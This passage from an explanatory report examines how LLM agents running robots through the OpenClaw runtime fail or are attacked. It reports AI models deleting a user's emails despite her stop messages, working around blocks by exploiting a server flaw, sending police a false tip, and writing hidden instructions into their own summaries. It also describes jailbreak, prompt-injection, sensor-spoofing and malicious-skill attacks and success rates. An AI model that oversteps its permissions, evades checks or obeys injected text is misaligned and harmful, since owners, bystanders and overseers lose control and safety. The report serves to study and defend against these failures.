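Compaction explains why the instruction disappeared, but the instruction was a weak safeguard even before that. Like a speed limit saved in the robot's memory file, it was only text, and no code blocked delete commands until Yue approved them. If the instruction had stayed in the agent's context, the agent would have been more likely to follow it but could still have broken it. Lima and colleagues repeated their most important safety rules in several parts of their agent's instructions, and it still occasionally broke them during long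 tasks.

A summary can also add instructions that nobody gave. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. A rule that the owner gives only in conversation could be lost or contradicted each time the list fills up and is summarised.

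Yue used her phone to try to stop the agent. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent four messages, ranging from a question about what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. One possible reason is that a message sent mid-task has to wait until the runtime next passes it to the model. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent then wrote that it had broken the rule and would not do so again, but this assurance gave her inbox no more protection than the original instruction.

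### Round the obstacle

Anthropic searched for unintended actions by Claude in records of its own tests and its staff's use of the models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups the cases into four categories. Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token (a digital pass), and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

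In one case, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's public analysis tool for a calculation, but the tool returned an error. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server to complete the calculation. Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

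Some cases involved no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented sighting. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later.

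Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, but the report covers only cases in which something went wrong and gives no rate for Claude's work as a whole. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single outputs. If OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes and each turn takes five outputs, the agent produces 240 a day and reaches 10,000 in about six weeks. At the upper limit of Anthropic's figure, the owner could expect roughly one workaround in that time. A home robot's rate could be much lower or higher, because the robot would meet different obstacles.

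Rates from tests may not carry over to ordinary use either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Raw totals are even harder to interpret. The tens of thousands of incidents in Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

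Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The cutoff had previously covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. The company also stopped some public evaluations, moved others offline, limited Claude's web tools and began moving internal agents to centrally managed computers with stronger containment. It is repairing or removing training exercises that encourage Claude to get round restrictions. When Anthropic tried new measures to detect and block these actions, they stopped every reported case, but this is a minimum requirement because the company already knew those cases.

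Anthropic also acknowledged that training Claude to behave well is not enough, at least in the short term. It announced no change to web access in its customer products, so these protections may not apply to someone who runs Claude through OpenClaw at home.

An agent's workaround can do harm even when it fails. Mediafax describes an OpenAI agent that already had the data it needed but, without permission, uploaded a file to a public service to get a source its browser could cite. Another model uploaded a photograph to use an outside image search. Both uploads succeeded, but the first agent did not get a citable source and the second model's image search failed.

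On the wheeled robot, a dirty distance sensor might make the driving program report an obstacle and refuse to move. An agent with a shell could discover that publishing speeds directly to the robot's topic still turns the wheels. The agent could do this without malice, because any safety check that stops the robot, whether faulty or working, keeps it from finishing the task. This example is a prediction based on what agents have done with websites and servers.

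### A wrong picture of the room

Mobipick's agent got its information about the tables only from short statements, such as which object was on which table. Other programs produced these from what the arm's camera had seen. The statements can go out of date as soon as the robot drives off or a person moves something. The agent's instructions warned about this, but in some runs it put an object down without checking that the table had free space.

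In a longer experiment, the agent had to move everything to one table. It sensibly used a box to carry several things at once, but it set the box down without looking at the table again. This caused no problem because the table still had plenty of room. While the arm was gripping a bleach bottle, one of its cables pulled too tight and triggered the emergency stop. The scene summary included details such as the robot's location, the objects and the arm's posture, but nothing that would reveal a taut cable.

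In another experiment, the agent did remember to look first. It had to carry a box with a multimeter inside, and it could not inspect a table while holding the box without tipping the multimeter out. It went to the destination, checked the surface, and only then fetched the box. One such success doesn't guarantee that it will check first on the next run.

A model can also be wrong about whether its environment is real. In one of Anthropic's October cases, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. When Anthropic assessed earlier, more serious security incidents, it also found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Robot developers often send the same commands to a simulator and to the real machine. An agent that mistakes the real machine for the simulator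 could try a risky movement because it believes a crash would do no damage.

### When the effect is physical

An error is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state, which on a computer usually requires a copy. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot moved old emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. Owners can back up files and keep earlier versions of code. Some digital actions can't be reversed this way. Nobody can unsend a false tip, and deleting a public upload doesn't remove the copies that other people have made.

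Physical errors are more often hard to undo than software errors. A robot that has driven one metre too far can usually drive back, but moving an arm back to its starting position doesn't repair the cup it broke. Repair takes time and parts, and an injury may never heal completely. The agent may also make things worse by trying to undo its mistake, for example by pulling back a gripper that has caught on a cable.

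Physical damage can also happen before the model's next turn. Suppose an arm moving down at 10 centimetres per second hits a table, and the arm and table together resist with 10 newtons for every millimetre of further movement. If nothing limits the motors, a tenth of a second after contact the arm is pressing with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram load. A model that needs three seconds to respond would be too late to prevent this.

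Long actions add a further delay. Mobipick and Valdemar could check for events only between actions, so Valdemar could keep driving away from its shelter after its battery had run low. If a field robot starts a 120-metre leg from its charging station and gets a battery warning after 10 metres, it could return by driving 10 metres. If the agent notices the warning only at the end of the leg, the robot needs enough charge for another 230 metres, 110 to finish the leg and 120 to return. Lima and colleagues changed the agent's instructions but couldn't get it to check regularly, and even regular checks between actions would not interrupt a drive. Interrupting it would require monitoring that runs during the drive and a driving action that another program can cancel.

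In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) treat such delays mathematically as part of the machine's behaviour. In their framework, an agent may adjust a controller's settings, switch between control strategies or even change the goal while the machine runs. Each of these changes can affect stability. For instance, a correction based on an old position may push a robot further off course if it has already started to turn back. Their work is theoretical and does not record accidents.

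An error can do more harm when people are nearby. Yue was the only person who lost emails, but a robot can hit anyone who walks past, including a child or a visitor who doesn't know that an agent is driving it. The trials described so far record physical harm only to objects, with no reported injuries. GPT-6 Astra's unsafe arm movements damaged equipment, a drone hit a wall, and a four-legged robot dragged a bin along. Mobipick's user prevented the collision with the table. But there were few trials, and researchers were close by in most of them. Injuries from agents that run unattended in homes are a prediction, which assumes that the same errors will happen with nobody ready to press the stop button.

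Yue's remedy of ending every process on the computer also works less well for physical machines. It stops further changes to an inbox, but a wheeled robot may keep moving at the last speed it was given unless its motor board stops the wheels when commands cease. Losing power can make a four-legged robot collapse or an arm without brakes drop its load.

Cutting the motors is the most dangerous way to stop a drone in flight. From a height of 10 metres, it falls for about 1.4 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, hits the ground at 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres per hour. Hovering avoids the fall but uses up the battery and requires a reliable estimate of position. Landing immediately may bring the drone down on a road or a person. Stopping safely therefore requires controlled flight, and a program on the drone has to be able to manage that after the agent has stopped responding.

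## How can an attacker's text make the machine move?

An attacker can cause unwanted movements without touching the robot or breaking into its computer, just by getting the right sentence into something the agent reads, such as a chat message, a web page or a label on a box. The runtime adds all of these to the same message list as the owner's request.

### Orders and information in one stream

In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so the database treats the text only as data. A language model has no separate input for data. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), Willison writes that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". The model predicts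 what comes next from the whole sequence.

Developers can label untrusted text, train the model to give real instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming text. In *prompt injection is not sql injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that doesn't make one. The agency warns in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

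Models take some account of where text comes from. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) gave a simulated kitchen robot an order to break a mug and an egg. On average, the robot did half of the damage when the plain order was part of its task, and a fifth when the order was among its observations of the room. But when the researchers disguised the order as a system override or a contamination notice, where they placed it made little difference.

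The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a program with many rights that someone with fewer rights can trick into using them. For example, a visitor with no account on the robot's computer could leave a note on the table, and an agent that reads the note could carry out its instructions using the owner's account.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. For example, an agent might read a malicious email, collect the owner's passwords and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

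Unwanted movement requires only that the agent read untrusted content and be able to control the machine. Even if the owner of the wheeled robot deletes every password stored on the robot's computer, an attacker's text can still send it down the stairs. Access to private data makes this more dangerous. An attacker who controlled the agent could check the owner's calendar to see when the house is empty, then drive the robot's camera from room to room.

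### Messages from other people

A chat message is the most direct route, because the model receives it as a request. Early research on robots concentrated on this case, in which the person giving the commands is the attacker and uses a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something it has been trained to refuse.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated this with a program, RoboPAIR. One model drafts a request, another scores how harmful the robot's answer is, and a third checks that the robot could carry it out. The first model then revises the request, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tried seven harmful tasks, five times each, on Nvidia's Dolphins driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 that used GPT-3.5. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on each system. Plain requests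 succeeded five times on Dolphins, once on the Jackal and three times on the Go2. Dolphins only wrote driving plans for video clips, but the Go2 physically carried out the actions.

A much simpler method worked almost as well. After a refusal, the researchers asked for the same movement without mentioning its purpose, and succeeded in 35, 32 and 34 attempts. A command to walk forward one metre is dangerous if somebody is standing there, but its wording may not reveal that. The researchers also got the model to turn off the Go2's obstacle avoidance through a switch in the robot's command list.

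In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) spoke harmful requests to real robot arms that used GPT-4 Turbo as the planner. Their attacks had an average success rate of 68.57%, with 35 evaluations per attack, compared with 22.85% for plain requests. They also found that a model could refuse in words while still including the movement in the part of its answer that controlled the arm.

Later researchers ran more trials and studied attackers who have no right to give commands. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded in all of its first five runs but in only 61 out of 100.

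### Web pages, files and memory

In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an instruction in a web page and had an OpenClaw agent retrieve the page for an ordinary task. The agent dropped the task and gave the answer the page's author wanted. The demonstration produced only a line of text, and the paper gives no success rate for it.

A similar attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity did more harm. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny print in an online integration guide. Google's Gemini model read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a browser.

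An agent reads this type of guide when it connects a motor board or looks for a driver. During set-up, it reads a lot of text written by strangers and has its broadest permissions, so hidden instructions could do more damage then than during normal operation. A malicious skill can also introduce hidden instructions.

An instruction can also outlast the conversation where the agent read it. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, which made the agent refuse a harmless request in later sessions, so an attacker needs to reach the agent only once. If a web page planted a false note that the hallway is closed, the wheeled robot's agent could refuse to drive there for weeks after the page disappeared.

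To remove such notes, the owner needs a record of where each piece of information entered the system, known as its provenance. Excluding untrusted memory files, as OpenClaw does, may not be enough, because an agent that summarises a web page in its daily notes may copy the false rule into a file that counts as trusted.

There is little research on this route for robots. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and found that few involved long-term memory, the software connecting a robot's programs, or trust between robots. They note that the number of papers reflects how much attention researchers have paid to a type of attack, not how dangerous it is.

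### Signs and speech

A robot with a camera or microphone can take in text from its surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs on models that choose a drone's landing place, identify a car for a drone to follow, or decide whether a vehicle should brake. They optimised each sign's wording and colours on one set of pictures, then tested it on new pictures. They also printed signs for a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the attacker's aim.

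| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a landing roof (simulated) | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Identify a police car (simulated) | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Drive in traffic (recorded pictures) | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Real car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real car, sign at the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

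InternVL2.5, a small open model, often made the attacker's choice even without a sign, so the signs changed fewer of its decisions than the right-hand column suggests. GPT-4o, since overtaken by newer models, was better at reading the signs and also easier to mislead. In one case with the real car, it identified a collision risk but still chose to proceed because the sign implied that driving on was safe.

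Burbano and colleagues also ran complete simulated landings. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the debris-covered roof diverted it in 92% of runs.

A sign with arbitrary text is much less effective than a carefully designed one. For GPT-4o's landing decisions, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, while signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's standing instructions and can practise on the same model beforehand. A robot that ignored all signs would resist the attack, but it would also ignore a road worker's stop sign.

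Dorzhiev tested text and speech on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot that runs ROS 2. The robot reads an object's label, a model chooses zone A or zone B, and ordinary code turns the choice into a speed. Dorzhiev added an order to go to the wrong zone in three forms: an open command to disregard the task, text formatted like a system message, and text imitating the markers that separate messages. Each of five models received each form 100 times.

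The robot went to the wrong zone in 83.5% of the 1,500 runs. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 3n obeyed every time, while Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never obeyed the open command but always obeyed the other two forms. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed in 99, 93 and 61 of the 100 runs for each form. In the form with 61 successes, 15 runs failed only because the server answered too late, so the model obeyed in 61 of the 85 runs it answered in time.

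Dorzhiev tested spoken attacks with a synthetic voice, running each of three forms 30 times on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They succeeded 30, 30 and 29 times, even though the transcription program badly garbled one of them. A filter for suspicious wording stopped the known written attacks, but two of 19 reworded versions got past it in 58 of 60 runs.

The label pictures were computer-generated and the speech came from audio files, so the tests didn't measure how often a real robot would read a label across a room or understand a voice over the noise of its own motors. The results apply only to how models respond once the words have reached them.

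### False sensor readings

An attacker can also falsify the sensor readings that a program turns into a description of the room for the model. Dorzhiev's robot had a simulated lidar with 360 distance readings. A program grouped them into eight directions, described each as clear or close, and put the description into the model's standing instructions. Dorzhiev then published false readings on the lidar's ROS 2 topic.

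A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left in all 30 runs, and false obstacles on every side made it stop in all 30. It also stopped in all 30 runs where only the front was clear, although it could have driven forward. The wording filter gave no protection because it checked labels and speech but not the lidar description.

This attacker already has access to the robot's internal network and, with ROS 2's default settings, could send speed commands directly. The false readings give no extra control over the wheels, but they make the attack harder to notice, because the log shows an obstacle followed by a sensible reaction, and a monitor that compares the movement with the model's decision finds no mismatch. Authentication on the ROS 2 network would keep this attacker out.

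An attacker can also falsify a robot's lidar readings from outside with light pulses, and its satellite positioning with false radio signals. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting errors can spread to navigation and cause collisions. Authentication doesn't help against these attacks, because the false data come from the robot's own sensor.

### Robots that share a planner

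Nagaraja and colleagues simulated a kitchen where robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. GPT-4o-mini received all the robots' observations together and chose an action for each robot. The study had 252 runs, usually five per condition. The researchers inserted the attack text directly, so their rates are upper limits for a robot that has to read a notice with its camera.

In tests with two robots, Alice and Bob, a false contamination notice in Alice's observations led Bob to commit sabotage in all five runs. When the notice was only in Bob's observations, Alice never committed any. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of the robots in the prompt and suggest that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches Bob's text. This explanation is doubtful, because the model receives both sets of observations before it writes any action.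 It may instead tend to give extra jobs to robots further down the list. Bob did most of the damage even when both robots' observations contained the notice.

In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with several robots, the robots completed both their own task and the sabotage. An owner who checked only that the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

Giving each robot its own call to the model helped. In a repeat of the experiment, Bob joined the sabotage in three of five runs with a shared call and in none with separate calls. But the robots still shared a memory, and the researchers wrote a new notice that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the other food. The notice entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in four. In one run, Bob broke the egg after finishing his own task.

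### Attacks that keep a robot still

A false warning can stop a machine from doing its job without causing a collision. This kind of attack is called denial of service. Nagaraja and colleagues told a single kitchen robot that the fridge was leaking coolant and that the food should go in the bin. In nine of ten runs, the robot did neither the original task nor the attacker's version, and it put no food in the fridge in any of the ten. Without the warning, it completed the original task in seven of ten runs. Dorzhiev's false lidar readings also kept a robot from doing its job, although it was free to drive.

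A robot can also cause harm by stopping. One of Robey and colleagues' seven tasks was to block an emergency exit. Speed caps and emergency stops offer no protection in that case, because the robot is already standing still.

Some warnings are true, so a robot should check them against a second source rather than ignore them, for instance by comparing the lidar with a camera or by looking for coolant on the floor. Dorzhiev's controller did not compare sources. The second source must be independent of the first, so a web page and a memory note copied from it count as only one source.

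### From robot planners to a shell

None of these robot experiments used a runtime like OpenClaw. Most used purpose-built planners, which were designed to feed text or sensor data to a model that chose from a limited set of actions. On the wheeled robot, a sign affects the agent only if the agent takes a picture or another program passes it text from the camera. An attacker who tapes a sign to the wall can't be sure that either will happen, unless the agent's heartbeat includes photographing the room.

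An attack must also produce commands that the robot can execute. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. Shell access reduces this obstacle, because an agent that can work out how to drive an unfamiliar motor board for its owner can do the same for an attacker, who then only needs to name the goal.

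Longer attacks were less successful in the kitchen. With the more persuasive notices in the robot's observations, GPT-4o-mini completed on average 63% of a two-step sabotage but 15% of a four-step one. Newer models can carry out much longer tasks, which could make long attacks more successful, but they may also be better at recognising injected instructions. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

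The evidence from general-purpose agents is more direct but involves no robots. Besides the attacks on OpenClaw and Antigravity, AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes a real compromise of the coding tool Cline. The title of a problem report hijacked an AI bot that sorted such reports, which led to the theft of publishing passwords and the release of a malicious software package. Text can hijack agents with shell access, and these agents can also operate robots, so a web page could plausibly move a robot through OpenClaw. However, no one has measured a success rate for the whole chain with a current model.

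A shell also increases the possible damage. A false label could send Dorzhiev's robot to the wrong zone at its normal speed. That trip might be safe, but nobody would have authorised it. If an agent with a shell obeyed similar text, it could bypass the speed caps or copy the owner's passwords.

Even a model that never obeyed a hidden instruction could still be attacked. Willison describes a case from August 2026 in which a website compromised the environment of a Claude coding agent, although the model followed no malicious instructions from the site. Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malware, but the automatic safety check, which had allowed the malware to start, blocked the command.

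## How can an attacker take over the runtime itself?

An agent runtime is ordinary software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may not need to mislead the model. Between January 31 and April 15, 2026, people filed 470 security advisories, or formal reports of flaws, against OpenClaw. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted them by the part of the program they affected. The gateway had the most, with 121, of which 7 were critical and 47 were high severity. The connections to chat services had 119, and the code that decides which commands may run had 77. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads. These numbers partly reflect where people looked, because OpenClaw became famous before it had a settled process for handling security reports.

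Thirteen of the chat flaws weakened the list of approved senders. The gateway identified people by a display name or username, which somebody else could adopt, instead of by their permanent account number. If the owner of the wheeled robot had approved a relative this way, anyone who took the relative's name could have sent the robot commands. The fixes stopped the gateway from matching senders by name.

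### A web page that connects to the gateway

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, which keeps out strangers on the internet. But the owner's browser also runs on that computer, and every web page it opens can run code in the browser. Browsers normally prevent one site's code from reading another's data, but in early 2026 most still let a page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program on the same machine. The gateway uses WebSockets, and it did not distinguish a malicious page's connection from one made by the owner's own tools.

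Elad Luz of Oasis Security found that this was enough to take over some gateways through a flaw known as ClawJacked. Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that the gateway relaxed its protections for local connections. It let some types of client connect without checking which website the connection came from, approved new local devices without asking the owner, and set no limit on wrong passwords. In the laboratory, a page could try more than 300 passwords a second, enough to get through 10,000 common ones in about half a minute. At that rate, trying every combination of twelve random letters and digits would take hundreds of billions of years.

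The attack therefore depended on a weak password. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), says that the gateway had to use a password instead of a long random token, and that the owner had to open the attacker's page, so Techzine's claim that the attack needed no user interaction is too strong. Techzine also gave 2026.2.26 as the first safe version, while the advisory and Luz both give 2026.2.25. OpenClaw released the fix within 24 hours of the vulnerability report. The gateway now checks which website a direct browser connection comes from, limits failed login attempts from browsers, even local ones, and no longer silently approves browsers as new devices.

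An intruder who guessed the password could do nearly everything the owner could. Luz lists reading old conversations, sending the agent messages, changing the gateway's settings, editing the agent's memory files, installing skills and adding scheduled jobs. On the wheeled robot, the intruder could schedule a drive for three in the morning, and the job would remain after the browser disconnected.

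An earlier flaw, which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published on February 1 as NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), could be exploited even if the owner's password was strong. The gateway's control page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the owner's access token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes how an attacker could obtain the token when someone clicked a malicious link, then change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the computer. A gateway that accepted only local connections was vulnerable too, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

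The two flaws had different technical causes, but both attacks reached the computer through the owner's browser, so a home router that blocks incoming connections would not have stopped them.

### Gateways on the open internet

Attackers can reach some gateways without going through a browser. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of AI agents, attributes this to misconfigured containers (isolated packages for running software), installation on rented cloud servers, and owners who deliberately open the gateway.

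Estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw instances differ widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the titles of the gateway's control pages, while SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for control panels. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the number of network addresses found in SecurityScorecard's scan, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported the number of separate installations at those addresses. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compared a later SecurityScorecard figure with a new search of Censys data. The highest estimate is a second-hand figure in ASTELD.

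| Date in 2026 | Exposed gateways | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Web page titles | Censys |
| Reported February 9 | 28,663 addresses, 40,214 installations | Live scan of the internet | SiliconANGLE, Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | 135,000 | Technical traits of the server's replies | CyberDesserts |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Technical traits of the server's replies | CyberDesserts |
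| Late March | About 500,000 or more | Live checks, without further detail | *ASTELD* |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, but it compares results from two different companies. Measured exposure nearly tripled between the January and March searches of Censys data, but those searches looked for different traits. Neither comparison shows a reliable trend. The two figures for late March differ by a factor of eight.

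Most of the exposed gateways that Censys found still required a token, so an attacker who can reach a gateway cannot necessarily use it. SecurityScorecard considered 12,812 installations vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on them from elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine puts the vulnerable share at 63% of the observed deployments, whereas SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. None of these counts shows how many gateways control a robot or other machine.

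### Skills from strangers

An owner can also expose the runtime to attack by installing a malicious or vulnerable skill. A malicious skill is written to do harm, while a vulnerable one may have an honest author but contains a weakness that someone else could exploit. For example, a skill that drives a robot to a named room might copy the text of the room's label into a shell command without checking it. A person who could change the label might then be able to run a command.

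Within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, malicious skills appeared on ClawHub, its public marketplace. The security company Koi put the number at 341 in the title of a report listed by the SANS Internet Storm Center. By February 26, Luz put it at over 1,000 and described the skills as fake add-ons that installed password stealers and backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a computer.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill advertised as a way to fetch stock prices. Its instructions listed a helper program as a requirement, and the agent presented this to the owner as a normal installation step. The helper was malware, and the skill had no financial function. Limits on the agent's own commands would not have prevented this, because the owner was supposed to run the program. A robot's owner expects to install drivers and helper programs, so a false request like this would look ordinary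 during set-up.

The most widely quoted figure about skills comes from a study of 31,132 publicly available agent skills, which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, or about 8,100. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to Cisco, but *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a research paper called *Agent Skills in the Wild*, so Cisco may have been relaying other people's work. A vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious, and neither source says the sample came only from ClawHub.

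Trojan's Whisper is about malicious skills that look harmless. OpenClaw lets a skill add text to the model's standing instructions when the agent starts, before the owner has typed anything. Liu and colleagues found 134 popular ClawHub skills that use such start-up features. They wrote 26 malicious skills whose added text presented harmful actions as good practice. In one, the text described a project's version history as temporary files. When the user later asked for more disk space, the agent deleted the history.

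The researchers tested each skill with two everyday requests on six models, making 312 runs in a simulated developer's home folder with fake passwords. The attacks' success rates ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%. These figures are probably averages over categories of attack, because neither matches a whole number of successes in the 52 runs each model had. The paper's introduction gives 78 requests and success rates of up to 89%, which don't match the experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most susceptible model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most resistant. Newer models have since replaced all three.

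"Success" had three meanings in this study. For ten skills, the agent had to carry out a harmful action. For eight, it only had to give unsafe advice, and for the remaining eight it had to insert something like an advertisement. The overall rates therefore don't show how often an agent would damage a computer. The researchers ran the requests without malicious skills on only one model, DeepSeek-V3. Even then, it scored 0.5 in the category of changes that keep running afterwards, so the skills may not have caused all the successes there.

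The evidence is clearer that scanners miss most of these skills. Of three scanners, two flagged only one of the 26 skills each, and the third flagged none. A commercial checking service gave the ten most dangerous skills an average risk score of about 20 out of 100, but gave 100 to a well-known skill that openly modifies the system. A scanner can recognise a suspicious command more easily than a false claim about what counts as routine work. For the wheeled robot, a skill might falsely claim that calibration includes removing the speed cap. The agent would not act on it until the owner complained that the robot was slow.

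OpenClaw has added some checks on skills. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that by February 2026 the project was scanning skills for malware with VirusTotal. In April, Suwansathit and colleagues still found no digital signature or similar check to show that an installed skill was the one its author had published. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, from October 2026, owners can supply their own program that allows, flags or blocks each installation. The same document advises treating skill folders as trusted code. The runtime can load an edited skill on the agent's next turn, so a skill that was safe when installed may become unsafe if another program can write to its folder.

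### An agent that removes its own protections

An attacker who controls the agent for a few minutes can try to make that control permanent. The agent's settings, skills and program code are files on the computer, and an agent with the owner's rights can change most of them.

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM ran penetration tests, or authorised break-ins, on two commercial agent products and gained control of the container in which each agent ran. The developers of one product had relied on their existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. The researchers then reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. They concluded that hidden instructions could in theory lead an agent to alter its own settings or code and switch off its security features one after another. If the owner had also enabled administrator commands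 without a password, a hijacked agent could change the users' passwords and keep control of the computer.

They did not demonstrate this on OpenClaw, but later advisories document flaws of this kind. The agent's tool for managing the gateway could at the time also change settings. GCVE's *GHSA-V3QC-WRWX-J3PW* (2026) records that an agent could use it to turn off command approval without the owner noticing. Version 2026.3.28 fixed this. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* then showed that the list of settings the agent could not change had omitted several, including the sandbox rules, plugins and the gateway's login. Version 2026.4.20 added them to the list.

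Developers have to update a list of forbidden settings every time they add a sensitive one, and they had not kept this list up to date. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of settings that the agent may change, and the gateway rejected changes to any others, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026). The agent therefore could not change a new setting unless a developer allowed it.

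OpenClaw has since removed this tool's ability to change settings. According to the October document, an agent now sends a request to a separate part of the program, which applies the current session's permissions. In a restricted session, a person must approve the change. Under the default, called Full Access, permitted changes still go through without an approval prompt.

An agent outside a sandbox can also use the shell to edit the settings file directly. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator. The restrictions on the tool therefore protect the settings only if the owner also restricts the shell and the file tools.

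On the wheeled robot, an attacker with the same access could change the list of approved senders, a validator that runs under the owner's account, and the speed limit in the driver. Restarting the computer would not undo these changes, because the gateway would start again with the attacker's settings.

### From the gateway to the wheels

An intruder who controls the gateway can pose as the owner and ask the agent to drive the robot. They can also run a command directly on the robot's computer, which bypasses any refusal by the model.

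Running the gateway on a laptop and attaching the robot's computer as a device gives only limited protection. The robot's computer keeps its own list of permitted commands, but Luz found in February that an intruder could change these lists on attached devices. OpenClaw's trust model treats the gateway and its approved devices as a single area of trust, so a command that arrives through the gateway counts as the owner's.

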